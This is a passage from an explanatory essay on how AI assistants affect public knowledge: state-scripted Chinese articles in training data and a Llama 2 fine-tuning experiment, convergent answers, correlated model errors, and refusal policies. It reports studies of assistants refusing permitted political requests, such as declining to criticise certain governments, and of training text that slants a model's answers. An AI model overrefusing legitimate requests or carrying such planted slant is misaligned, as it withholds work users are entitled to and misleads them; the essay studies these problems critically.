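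Waight and colleagues started with articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64% of the total and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

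Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Other websites had copied the rest, so a developer that excluded official sites from its training data would still include most of the material. A model may also learn from a hundred copies of the same script as if a hundred writers agreed, even though the copies contain no more information than one.

The researchers tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, a small model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date, had a weaker effect, so exposure to Chinese news does not fully explain the scripted articles' influence.

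Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov reports that the share in a further comparison ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries with largely distinct languages, models also described the government more favourably in the local language when the country's press was less free.

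None of these results is conclusive alone, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model that learned from them would reflect this even without state influence. The Llama 2 experiment makes the researchers' explanation more convincing because they changed the training text directly. The researchers also reproduced their main results on models that were current when the article appeared.

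Counting refusals would not reveal this influence, because the model answers the question. Users would miss it too, because someone who gets a Chinese state newspaper's phrases from an American assistant has no way to tell where they came from, whereas the newspaper's readers know who publishes it.

### Answers that resemble one another

Even without a government's influence, models may converge on similar answers because their developers use similar data and methods. Jiang, Chai and colleagues measured this similarity in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), using 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations. They generated 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more alike two lists are, the closer their similarity score is to 1. In 79% of cases, the average score among one model's answers to the same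 request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 answers seemed to form a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

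Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this test on 15 newer models and reanalysed some of the original data. In the new answers, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. There were also many rare metaphors, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a train. Much of this variety came from five models that offered several metaphors at once. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85% used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

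Their more important objection is that two answers to the same request get a high similarity score partly because they have the same subject and format. An essay arguing that Covid-19 came from a laboratory and one arguing that it came from a market would both mention Wuhan, bats and early cases, so they might well score high despite disagreeing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so correcting for shared subject and format reduces the apparent convergence but doesn't eliminate it.

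In the revised version of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues more carefully describe the two groups only as prominent regions of the plot, and say that their comparison with unrelated answers merely indicates the scale. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, and if most people also compare time to a river, the models have not narrowed the range of answers.

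Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did compare models with people in *We're Different, We're the Same*. They gave standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object, to human volunteers and a wide range of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how the answers were structured. This is better evidence of convergence across models, but it concerns creativity, and models that give similar answers on these tests might still present a wide range of political arguments.

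### Effects on what people write and believe

People who get similar suggestions can produce more similar work. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more alike than the stories people wrote alone, so the collection became less varied even though each writer had a good reason to use the model.

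An experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He is closer to political argument, because their participants wrote persuasive essays. Some worked alone, some with GPT-3, and some with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Only the essays written with InstructGPT became more alike. The participants' own text was as varied as before, and the loss of variety came from the model's additions. This suggests that training a model to give answers people like can reduce variety even when the model refuses nothing.

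Assistants can influence opinions as well as wording. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a later survey shifted towards it. They were using the assistant for help with writing, so they had less reason to be on guard than the people who debated models in the persuasion experiments.

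A small shift matters more when it is the same for everyone. Suppose a million people each estimate something on a 100-point scale, with independent errors of about 20 points. The errors nearly cancel, and the average will typically be off by only 0.02 points. If a widely used assistant shifts everyone's estimate two points in the same direction, which no individual would notice, the average will be off by two points, a hundred times as much.

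The experiment used GPT-3 with a slant the researchers chose, so it does not show how far today's assistants move opinion in ordinary use. Rival assistants with opposite slants would also partly offset each other. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that a model's region of origin influences how it judges political figures. Assistants from different regions might therefore increase disagreement between countries while reducing it within each one.

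### Models of knowledge collapse

Some researchers worry that these effects could compound. In *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, Andrew Peterson describes a community whose members can learn about the world in two ways. They can do a full search, which sometimes turns up rare knowledge, or they can ask an AI system, which is cheaper but returns only knowledge near the centre of the distribution. If the AI is cheap enough, too few people do full searches, and the community loses knowledge that lies far from the centre. In Peterson's standard case, a 20% discount on AI-generated content leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they would be with no discount.

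A simple calculation shows how such losses could accumulate. Suppose that views on some question follow a bell curve and an assistant never mentions those more than two standard deviations from the average, which are about 5% of the total. The views it presents will have a spread about 12% smaller than that of the views people hold. If each generation's views form a bell curve with the same spread as the views the assistant presented to the previous generation, and the assistant continues to omit the outermost 5%, the spread after five rounds will be little more than half what it was.

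This result depends on nobody bringing the rare views back. Peterson's learners can do so by choosing the full search once they see that it is worthwhile, so collapse is not inevitable in his model. Real assistants also do not have a fixed cut-off. The ones in the 2025 refusal test would explain an unpopular position if asked, but users will not ask about a position they have never heard of.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar analyse a different danger in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, good decisions require both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make an effort to learn about their own circumstances also add a little to general knowledge. An AI that gives accurate personal recommendations makes this effort less worthwhile. Each person's decisions may improve at first, but general knowledge grows more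 slowly. If people readily cut back their effort and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. An AI of intermediate accuracy can therefore be better for society than a more accurate one.

If an assistant gives a doctor a good answer about how to treat an unusual case of pneumonia, she may not investigate the case herself, and so may never publish an observation that would have helped other doctors. But Acemoglu and his co-authors assume in their model that only human effort produces new general knowledge, which becomes less realistic as AI systems do more research themselves. Their pessimistic conclusion also depends on how much people reduce their effort, which experiments would have to measure. They find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, and Hayek would have recommended the same.

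In Peterson's model, an assistant that refuses to present unusual positions does harm because it withholds the knowledge that is already in short supply. In the model by Acemoglu and his co-authors, an assistant that withholds a recommendation might do some good by leaving people a reason to investigate. An assistant could act on both models by supplying arguments freely and giving verdicts more sparingly.

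### What assistants add to the range

Whether assistants narrow the range of viewpoints people encounter depends on what those people would have read otherwise. Most people form an opinion about the origin of Covid-19 from one or two news sources, often ones they already agree with. An assistant that answers every question of the form "What are their arguments?" gives them easy access to positions that none of their friends or newspapers would defend. In the 2025 test, the models from outside China answered all 24 such prompts. A model that gives millions of users the same explanation may still widen the range of viewpoints each of them encounters.

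This benefit depends on users asking for it. A user who just asks what caused the pandemic gets the model's default answer, and the research on metaphors suggests that defaults can be quite uniform. But rare metaphors also appeared, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A user who asks for five explanations, or for the one that experts most often overlook, will probably get more variety than one who asks for the answer. A developer could also have its assistant mention other serious positions unprompted.

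Convergence is also not always a loss. If every assistant says that vaccines do not cause autism, users hear fewer positions than they would from a random sample of websites, but they are better informed. Variety helps a group when it adds new information or makes mistakes cancel out, and an assistant that invented doubts for the sake of variety would do neither. Mill would still want someone to argue against the accepted view, but users can get that argument by asking an assistant for it.

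Uniformity is harder to defend on a question that divides experts. If virologists and intelligence agencies disagree about where Covid-19 came from while every assistant gives the same probability, the assistants' agreement probably reflects shared training more than the strength of the evidence. Their agreement would be reassuring only if they had reached their answers independently, and similar answers can't show that, because models that share a mistake also give similar answers.

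### What a refusal policy could change

Developers have the most control over outright refusals to present a position. Refusal rates changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025, and models from the same period still differ widely. The Future of Free Speech argues that the models' training data are probably similar, so companies' design choices must be decisive in how the models respond to political requests. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also supports this. One of these Google models will criticise the King of Thailand and the other refuses, so the subject itself does not force a refusal.

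This part of the narrowing is now fairly small for users of American and French models who ask what a position's supporters say. It remains substantial for users who want something to publish, and it affects some positions more than others. Even a modest refusal rate can do real damage if the refusals all fall on critics of the same governments. Comparing matched requests, such as flyers against leaders of different countries or posts arguing for and against a laboratory leak origin, is therefore more informative than measuring the overall refusal rate.

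A refusal policy can also help keep the range of viewpoints from narrowing. The Claude models in the Oversight Board's study often declined to say whether a government deserved support and offered facts or several perspectives instead. The Board correctly counted these replies as refusals. But Askell and Carlsmith recommend this restraint about giving verdicts, and it may preserve variety of opinion as long as the user still gets the arguments.

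Refusal rules have little effect on what a model says when it answers. To change those answers, developers would have to look at the training data, the ratings that reward some answers over others, and the instructions that set the model's defaults. Even if Anthropic removed every refusal to criticise Xi Jinping, Claude might still describe him more favourably in Chinese than in English.

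## Errors that widely used models share

Similar answers from different assistants harm public knowledge only if they contain the same mistake. Nobody can yet check answers about the origin of Covid-19 for mistakes, so researchers have compared models on questions with known answers, such as exam questions and forecasts of events that have since happened.

### When two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, a public ranking of models by their test scores, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two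 models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Part of this overlap probably comes from the questions. Exam writers include wrong options that look right, and students who get a question wrong tend to choose the same ones.

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. This was also more likely if both models were accurate overall, even when their companies and architectures differed. Someone who replaces two mediocre assistants with two excellent ones will therefore see fewer mistakes, but the new assistants will be more likely to agree when both are wrong.

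Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure doesn't measure error alone. Still, applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom every model underrates, just as asking a second assistant doesn't help a user if it has the same misconception as the first.

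### Correlated forecasts

Multiple-choice tests show whether models make the same mistake but not how far wrong they are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the size of models' errors with 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, and Spiro calculated the error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from that probability.

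The errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the three are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen causes errors in everyone's forecasts. But all three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, and consulting more models does not remove a bias that they all share. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training slightly raised the correlation, so those questions do not explain it.

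### Results for newer models

Developers have replaced all three of Spiro's models, and most of the models on the leaderboards are even older. But if accurate models' errors overlap more, newer models could share a larger proportion of the errors they still make.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies to a prompt was better. On 400 pairs of replies with a known answer, each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker judges, made by giving each of five small models two styles of prompt, had an error correlation of only 0.21 and together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

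More independent evidence did not always produce better answers, because judges also have to be competent. Adding five of the weak judges to a panel of six leading models roughly doubled its effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority of this larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Shared errors also limit majority votes on questions of law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without web search. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. When models missed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

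The majority vote scored lower than the best model partly because it gave equal weight to much weaker models, the worst of which scored 57.7%. But weak voters don't explain the whole shortfall, because the 15 models averaged about 75%, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user who saw all 15 answers would not have known which model to believe.

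Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations, though the estimate rests on only 17 problems. The gap arises because a few problems that every model gets wrong hardly affect an average over pairs. No vote among the models can get those problems right.

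Asking one model many times helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 fairly small models make rough estimates of quantities. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%. If the model's errors on each question had been free of bias, the reduction would have been at least 74%. When copies of a model debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their accuracy hardly improved. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, and no mixture of them was more accurate than the best single model.

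### Making use of the differences

Some methods of combining models do better than a simple vote. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected forecasts from 15 models and used their record on 160 questions to set each model's weight on 94 later ones. The weighted forecast was more accurate than any single model's. The method gave larger weights to models whose errors differed from the others'. It gave nine of the 15 a negative weight, so a higher forecast from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast.

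Weighting the models' forecasts improved their accuracy, but only to slightly better than always saying 50%. Douven scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower scores are better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The weighted forecast scored 0.241, and the plain average of the models scored 0.313. The models were at a disadvantage because they had to answer without searching the web. But even when Douven compared them with prices on a prediction market from about the time each model's training data ended, the market's errors were roughly half as large.

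*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that groups of models chosen for their differences gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, by up to 4.3 per 100 questions. A company could use such methods to check its own assistant. Ordinary users who ask two or three assistants about a virus have no record of past errors to calculate the weights from, so they are likely to judge by whether the answers agree.

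Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) explain in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* why agreement can mislead such users. Suppose three assistants are each right 90% of the time. All three will be wrong on one question in a thousand if their errors are independent, but on one in ten if they share every error. The user sees a unanimous answer in both cases.

Disagreement is normal among good advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that each side will have at least two advisers in about 61% of cases. If 20 imperfect assistants never disagreed about hard questions, users would have reason to doubt that the assistants were judging independently.

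### How much agreement to expect

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that earlier studies did not allow for the agreement that question difficulty produces. Two students who have never met will both answer the easiest exam question correctly and both fail the hardest, so their results will be correlated although neither copied. Jo and colleagues reanalysed Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. Most of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and on the smaller leaderboard some of it became slightly negative.

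However, the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. A question counts as hard if most models get it wrong, so if all the models have the same blind spot, the method will record it as difficulty. For example, when Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, but when they added models from other companies, the similarities among OpenAI's models became visible. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

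They conclude that the smaller leaderboard's data are not enough to tell whether its models share errors for any reason besides difficulty. The larger leaderboard has more varied models, which still show some agreement that difficulty does not explain. This agreement appears to be linked to who made the models and how.

Hossain and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using the weaker models to estimate difficulty and then measuring the correlation among the leading ones. The correlation barely changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is some evidence that the leading models share errors that difficulty doesn't explain, although the questions that weak models get wrong may not be the ones that strong models find hard.

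The choice of baseline matters less to someone deciding how much to trust agreement among models. If a question is so misleading that every model gives the same wrong answer, asking three of them does not help, whatever the cause of the error.

The cause of a shared error matters to a developer who wants to fix it. Different training data might correct an error caused by gaps in the data, but it would not make a hard question easy. If people also tend to get the question wrong, users would make the same mistake even if an assistant withheld its answer.

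### Whether people adopt the errors

Errors that models share affect public knowledge only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for signs of such adoption in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasters' joint prediction moved towards the language models' predictions, but it also moved towards the actual outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards outcomes, a gap of ten percentage points between forecasters and models was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

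This null result is weak evidence that people are unaffected. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, with errors about half as large as the best model's, so they had little reason to defer to it. Finally, Spiro used the first prediction recorded after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and the models whose forecasts were supposed to have influenced people did not yet exist.

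Spiro also compared errors by topic and found that models and people had overestimated the same kinds of event before ChatGPT appeared. There were only five topics, so this could be chance, but it would make sense if models had learned from what people wrote. An assistant with the same biases as its users would confirm mistakes that a colleague with different views might have corrected, though it would seldom lead users into new kinds of error.

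Evidence from people who share information suggests that errors can pass between them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reanalyses a forecasting tournament with 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams. Pairs of teammates, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training were wrong together no more often than others. The organisers may not have assigned people to teams at random, so the teams may have differed in other ways. The contrast is still relevant to assistants, which can give people a conclusion to copy or help them reason for themselves.

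### An illustration with 1,001 people

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,001 people vote on whether a virus came from a laboratory, and each, judging independently, has a 0.6 probability of being right. The majority would then be right almost always. Now suppose an assistant offers a verdict that is right 90% of the time, and a share s of the people adopt it.

If the verdict is right, the majority will be right too. If the verdict is wrong, the majority tends to be right only if s is less than one sixth, the same threshold as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model of an opinion leader.

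The majority's accuracy falls abruptly around this point. If 10% of people adopt a wrong verdict, the majority is still right 99.7% of the time. At 15% it is right about 76% of the time, and at 20% only about 8%. Once a quarter have adopted it, the group is no more reliable than the assistant, even though the other three quarters never consulted the assistant.

Outsiders might not notice such dependence. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that if people copy a source exactly as accurate as they are, the correlation between their answers is the square of the probability of copying. If that probability is one sixth, the correlation is less than 0.03.

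The assistant's verdict makes small groups more accurate. If five people are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. This rises to 79% if one of them adopts the verdict, and to 90% if at least three do. Without the verdict, a group needs about 40 independent members for its majority to be as accurate as the assistant.

The example overstates how accurate large crowds are because it assumes that people judge independently. If misleading shared evidence limits even the largest crowd to 80% accuracy, a verdict that is right 90% of the time makes the crowd more accurate even if everyone adopts it.

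### Verdict, evidence or refusal

An assistant can also give people evidence and leave the verdict to them. Suppose that evidence from both sides raises each person's accuracy from 60% to 70%. Suppose, by contrast, that every assistant refuses to present the evidence for one side, which happens to be the true one, and that each person's accuracy falls to 48%. If people still judge independently, the results are:

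| What assistants do | One person is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 60% | 68% | almost 100% |
| Give a verdict that everyone adopts | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Give evidence from both sides, no verdict | 70% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Refuse to give evidence for the true side | 48% | 46% | 10% |

Shared errors are therefore a stronger objection to uniform verdicts than to refusals to give them. If every assistant gives the same wrong answer about where Covid-19 came from, everyone who accepts it makes the same mistake, whereas if they all decline to answer, people will go on making different mistakes, many of which cancel out.

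Refusing to supply evidence can damage a group's judgment even without copying. In the last row of the table, nobody has copied anyone, and each person is right 48% of the time, only 12 points less than with no assistant. Because 48% is below one half, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. A partial refusal can have the same effect if it leaves people with a one-sided selection of evidence. The effect would be hard to detect, because the refusal would not change whether most individuals were right.

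A uniform refusal to discuss either side would probably do less harm, because it would not push everyone in the same direction. People would lose the improvement from 60% to 70%, but they could still outvote one another's mistakes. That loss would matter more in a small group or on a question where people barely do better than chance.

Shared errors can also affect which requests assistants refuse. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers during training. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model marks wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. If developers used such judges to decide which claims are false enough to refuse, several companies could refuse the same true claim without coordinating. Requiring several judges to agree would not reliably prevent this, since Hossain and colleagues point out that errors the judges share can still end up in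 the training data.

### When evidence without a verdict is better

Giving a large group evidence without a verdict beats both alternatives in the table, but the table assumes that people interpret the evidence independently. If all assistants present the same misleading selection of evidence, nearly everyone may draw the wrong conclusion. For a very large group, evidence therefore beats a verdict only if the evidence is misleading less often than the verdict is wrong.

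Readers will often make fewer errors if assistants present both sides fairly than if they give a verdict. A verdict depends on the same evidence as a summary, but it can also be wrong because the assistant reasoned badly. Readers who are given a summary can also add what they know themselves. Hayek's technician who remembers a broken freezer can combine that memory with an assistant's summary, but she makes no use of it if she simply accepts a verdict. Summaries may lose this advantage on technical questions, where an assistant might recognise that a striking piece of evidence is worthless and most readers would not.

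People also have to be able to use what they read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helps human judges correct themselves, which supports giving people arguments. But if most people stop reading at the first plausible paragraph, the order of the arguments may decide what they believe. Assistants that all begin with the same side would then create a new shared error.

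Withholding a verdict works badly for urgent personal questions. A parent whose child has swallowed a button battery needs to be told to go to hospital immediately. No majority will correct the parent's mistake, so the relevant column of the table is the first, where a verdict does much better than evidence. Shared errors are also a weaker objection to giving a verdict here. If a million people ask for advice that is right 90% of the time, about 100,000 of them will get bad advice whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlation makes it more likely that one mistake harms many people at once and that a second assistant will not catch it.

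It also works badly if the public knows very little. Suppose the 1,001 people are only guessing. Their majority is right half the time, but if a tenth of them adopt the assistant's verdict, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If each person is right only 40% of the time because of a common misconception, the unaided majority is almost always wrong, and a verdict that most people adopted would greatly improve on that. Evidence might be better still if it cleared up the misconception, but that takes time and attention.

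A developer cannot easily tell which questions are like this. It would have to know that the public judges them worse than its assistant does, and that the assistant, which learned from what the public writes, is not making the same mistake. Joshi places a similar burden on censors, but the developer's is lighter because users who receive a verdict can still ask for the evidence against it.

Whether people form their own judgment before seeing a model's verdict also matters. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes one method: a person and a machine judge separately, their answer stands if they agree, and a majority vote settles disagreements. An assistant could do something similar by asking users for their own estimate before giving its verdict. A doctor who wrote down her diagnosis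 first would then have a record of what she thought before the assistant disagreed. But a parent asking about a sick child should get an answer without having to guess first.

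## Proposed rules for refusals, tested on cases

A developer that wants its assistant to give evidence freely and verdicts sparingly still has to write down what the assistant should refuse. Lawyers, campaigners and developers have proposed rules for this, including viewpoint neutrality, competing views backed by reasons, the human-rights test for restrictions on speech, refusal only for harm, and variety across developers. These rules lead to mostly the same result for the Covid-19 request but to different results on more inflammatory subjects.

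### Viewpoint neutrality

Viewpoint neutrality means treating requests alike whichever side they favour. It resembles the "ideological neutrality" that Trump's 2025 order requires of models the government buys. OpenAI has a similar aim in testing its models for political bias. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the company wrote about 500 questions based on US party platforms and "culturally salient issues", wording each topic in five ways with different political slants.

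The rule is fairly easy to test because nobody has to decide which side is right. A tester submits two requests that differ only in the side they favour and compares the replies. But an assistant that refuses to argue either for or against a laboratory origin passes the test, even though its users learn nothing from it. The test can also reveal only biases covered by the pairs the tester chooses. Questions from American party platforms can reveal a bias between Republicans and Democrats, but not one between the King of Thailand and his critics.

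### Competing views with reasons

Zhang (2024), in *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, derives a rule from comparing language models to Holmes's market. In this comparison, statements compete in the training data, which for GPT-3 included 410 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from a general collection of web pages and 3 billion from Wikipedia. Statements that appear more often have an advantage, because a model trained to predict the next word tends to repeat what is common in its data. Developers want good answers but have reason not to intervene too much, just as Holmes wanted truth to emerge without much government help.

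Zhang finds the same flaws in public debate and model training. More information does not reliably produce better results in either. Established views dominate the training data, much as Ingber thought they dominated public debate, and the people who rate a model's answers are as biased as any other audience.

The comparison between training and a marketplace of ideas is more convincing about the market's flaws than about its competition. People in Holmes's market accept an idea after hearing its rivals, whereas a claim in training data gains an advantage when a hundred websites copy it, even if it persuades no one. The Chinese government's scripted articles gain an advantage this way. Frequency in the data is therefore even weaker evidence of truth than popularity is, which supports Zhang's conclusion that developers should not expect their models to converge on a single true answer.

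Zhang's alternative comes from a later article by Blocher, who argued in 2019 that free speech should develop knowledge, which requires good reasons as well as true beliefs. Zhang therefore argues that developers should have assistants offer competing views, each with "sufficient justifications", rather than refuse more requests. Even a false view may be acceptable if the reasons for it are good enough. Zhang opposes "zero-risk" policies, such as China's long list of prohibited outputs, because no developer can make a model's answers flawless.

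Zhang also argues that models only reflect problems already present in the information people publish, so schools and governments should share the work of fixing them. This is only partly right, because a model that invents evidence for a conspiracy theory adds a new falsehood.

It is unclear what the proposal implies for the user who wants the strongest case for a laboratory origin. Zhang cites Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of pluralism. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers in one reply, a "steerable" model adopts whichever perspective the user asks for, and a "distributional" model gives answers in the proportions found in some population. Here an Overton model would write an essay covering both sides, which is a partial refusal, while a steerable model would write what the user requested. The proposal works best if an assistant is steerable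 when the user names a side and presents the range of views when the user does not.

### The human-rights test

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, whose 2024 study tested chatbots on controversial prompts, judge companies' policies by international human rights law. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may restrict expression only through a clear and accessible law (legality) and only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals (legitimate aim). The restriction must be the mildest that would work (necessity) and must not do more harm than the aim justifies (proportionality).

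The Covenant binds states, so a developer can adopt the test only as a voluntary standard, though it would be a demanding one. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, which summarises Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama's work, describes the companies' policies as vague and broad, and attributes many refusals to fear of backlash, bad press or legal liability. A vague policy fails the legality requirement, and avoiding bad press is not a legitimate aim because Article 19 protects the reputations of others, not the reputation of whoever imposes the restriction.

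Saving people from false beliefs is not on the human-rights test's list of aims either. A developer that refused to argue for a laboratory origin because it thought the theory false would have to show that the belief threatened something on the list, such as public health. The test therefore excludes pure epistemic paternalism, whether or not censors are good judges of truth.

Caroline De Cock, who wrote the Techdirt article, adds that a conversation with a chatbot is more like jotting in a notebook than broadcasting, so developers should restrict it less. That fits proportionality, since an essay with one reader can do less harm than one with a million. But a user can publish a private answer within seconds, so the distinction is more useful when a user asks a question than when they request a leaflet.

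### Harm, and variety across developers

A developer could have its model refuse only when an answer would cause serious harm. OpenAI adopted a version of this rule in February 2025, when it said that no idea was inherently off limits. The rule's scope depends on what counts as harm. Under a narrow definition, it covers answers that give people new means of hurting others, such as a procedure for altering a virus. If harm also includes whatever readers might do after an essay persuades them, a nervous developer could use the rule to justify refusing almost anything.

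The last rule places no requirements on any single assistant. Each developer may be as one-sided as it likes, and users who want another view can go to a competitor, as newspaper readers do. Zhang suggests something similar, arguing that chatbots compete with other sources of information and that governments need to act only where competition fails. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* applied a similar argument to businesses that build products on the company's models. It gave them wide freedom to restrict what users can do, on the assumption that those that restricted too much would lose customers.

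### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI announced the current edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds it similar to the previous edition in philosophy and practice, and contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution.

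On contested topics, OpenAI still wants objectivity by default. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that users may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one on a guess that the user would like it. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be balanced on political questions, but they say this does not justify false balance. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, they want Claude to say so plainly.

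Both companies allow persuasive essays on request. OpenAI has also promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes, and Mowshowitz reports that the new edition leaves this commitment unchanged. The promise allows a single essay on abortion but probably rules out ten thousand versions of it, each aimed at a particular voter's fears.

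Neither company wants its model to volunteer political opinions. Askell and Carlsmith give the knowledge-based reason that a model with so many users could make opinion more uniform. They also compare Claude to professionals who serve the public and keep their politics to themselves. That comparison rests on fairness and trust, so it would hold even if Claude's opinions were always right. Under the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's rulebook, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, models should represent significant viewpoints from reliable sources "without imposing an editorial stance".

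OpenAI says the most about users' independent thinking. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but the user decides whether to send it. By the same reasoning, a model could tell a user that an essay leaves out the other side's evidence, but it should not refuse to write the essay in order to protect the user's beliefs.

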